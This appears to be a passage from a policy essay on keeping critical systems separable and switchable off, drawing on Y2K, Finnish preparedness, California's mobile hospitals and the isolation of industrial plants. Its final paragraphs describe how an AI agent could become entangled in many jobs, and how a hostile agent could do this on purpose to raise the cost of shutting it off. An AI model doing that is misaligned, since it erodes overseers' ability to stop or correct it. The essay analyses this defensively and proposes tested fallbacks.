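In the 1990s many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers had to find and repair these dates in millions of programs before 1 January 2000. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that American government and business would spend about $100 billion on the work. Few serious failures followed, although the United States could not process images from some spy satellites for several hours.

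Everyone faced this same deadline, and nobody could postpone it. Each company would suffer from its own faults, so it had a selfish reason to pay to fix them. American regulators made listed companies report their progress to investors, and Congress gave companies some legal protection for sharing what they had learned.

Some critics say much of the money was wasted, because countries that spent less also had few problems. Those countries generally depended less on computers, and they could install repairs that American companies had already paid for. But the critics may be partly right, since no one knows how many failures the spending prevented.

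Separability has no such deadline. The history of NIS2 shows that a legal date is a poor substitute, because governments can miss it and regulators can extend it. An annual drill with a fixed date and a published result might create some of the same pressure.

The year 2000 work was also mostly a one-off. As a shortcut, many programmers made programs read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, which would fail in 2020. New Scientist reported in January 2020 that this shortcut had caused several new faults, including parking meters in New York that had stopped accepting cards.

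### Finland's preparedness system

Finland has planned for interrupted supplies since the 1950s. Its National Emergency Supply Agency, founded in 1993, keeps stocks of essentials such as grain and fuel, and works with companies in each sector to plan for emergencies. The agency also runs exercises in which companies practise responding to large cyberattacks.

The money comes from a small levy on energy. It goes into a fund outside the state budget, so ministers don't have to choose each autumn between emergency stocks and schools. For many years the rate on electricity was 0.013 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a home using 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year paid 65 cents.

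Finland also builds preparedness into ordinary construction. Developers of large buildings must include a civil defence shelter, and the country now has about 50,500 of them, with room for 4.8 million people. In peacetime people use them as storerooms, car parks and sports halls, but the owners must be able to clear them within 72 hours. This approach spreads the cost over decades, but it is slow because coverage grows only when somebody builds something new, as with off-switches in AI chips.

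The system has had failures. When the agency opened its medical stores in 2020, some of the masks were past their expiry dates. It then bought Chinese masks that proved unsuitable for hospitals, and its director lost his job. Other countries might struggle to copy the system. Finland has a long border with Russia and its people remember being invaded, which makes the expense easier to justify. Sweden, next door and just as rich, ran down most of its emergency stocks after the Cold War and began rebuilding its civil defence in about 2015.

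### California's mobile hospitals

In 2006, to prepare for a possible bird flu pandemic, California began spending more than $200 million on emergency medical equipment. It bought three mobile hospitals with 200 beds each, 2,400 ventilators and 50 million protective masks. In 2011 a new governor faced a $26 billion deficit, and the state stopped paying to store and maintain the equipment. The Los Angeles Times and the newsroom Reveal found in 2020 that this saved at most $5.8 million a year, less than 3% of what the state had spent.

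When Covid-19 arrived, California was again looking for beds and ventilators. Most of its hospitals had enough beds that spring, which limited the harm, but officials could not have known this when they cut the programme in 2011. After five years without a pandemic, its upkeep looked like an expense with no return.

The upkeep of isolation points is just as easy to cut. A company that stops inspecting them saves money at once, and its network works as before. The company could make such cuts harder by reporting the date and result of its last drill to the board, next to the annual saving.

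### Risks that isolation itself creates

The weaknesses of an isolated plant, such as missed security patches and infected USB sticks, can still cause trouble after it reconnects. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to account for them both during isolation and after reconnection.

Missed patches matter less while a plant is cut off, because an intruder can't exploit a flaw in a machine he can't reach. In the European survey, 28% of organisations already take more than three months to fix critical flaws, so a three-month isolation would hardly change how quickly they patch. The danger rises when a plant reconnects, but the operator can reduce it by testing the missing patches on spare machines and reconnecting one link at a time.

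Files carried in by hand are a more immediate problem. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, could spread on USB sticks, which allowed it to reach isolated Iranian nuclear equipment. Suppose staff bring in ten files a week for 13 weeks, and one file in 1,000 contains malware that the scanner misses. The chance that at least one of the 130 files infects the plant is about 12%, and halving the number of files would almost halve that risk.

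Outside specialists often spot an attack because they can compare many customers' networks. A data diode can keep sending them logs while the operator's network is isolated. Without one, the operator needs its own people to read the logs.

Isolation is also inconvenient, which tempts people to bypass it. If isolation lasts for weeks, the operator needs a quick official way to bring in what people need.

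### When the attacker settles somewhere else

An attacker can respond to separation by moving. Suppose there are five places to hide, and removing the attacker from any of them would do 40 units of collateral harm. If a successful attack would do 100 units, the threshold for acting is 40%. If defenders then reduce the harm from removal to 4 units in four of the places, an attacker who can choose freely will move to the fifth, where the threshold is still 40%.

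Most attackers can't choose so freely. They take whatever stolen password or unpatched router they can find, and moving takes time and risks discovery, so separating four places out of five helps against them most of the time. Defenders facing a skilled intruder should begin with the places that are both easy to enter and harmful to shut off.

China's networks of hijacked routers show how persistent this problem can be. In April 2026, after the FBI had removed malware from two of these networks, American agencies and their partners warned that Chinese state-linked groups were using hijacked home routers and other connected devices on a large scale, ComplexDiscovery reported. The removals had worked, but people still depended on millions of old routers.

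A useful AI agent can become entangled without anyone planning it. Suppose a company first uses an agent to answer customers' emails, then to schedule repairs and order chlorine. If each job adds 3 units to the harm of switching the agent off, the threshold for stopping it rises from 3% with one job to 30% with ten. Each manager considers only one job, so nobody decides to raise the threshold tenfold. A hostile agent could cause this deliberately by doing its work well and offering to do more.

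The company can keep the threshold low by requiring a tested fallback before the agent takes on each job. If each fallback reduces the harm from 3 units to 0.3, even an agent with ten jobs has a threshold of only 3%. But staff have to keep practising all ten fallbacks, which again costs money every year.
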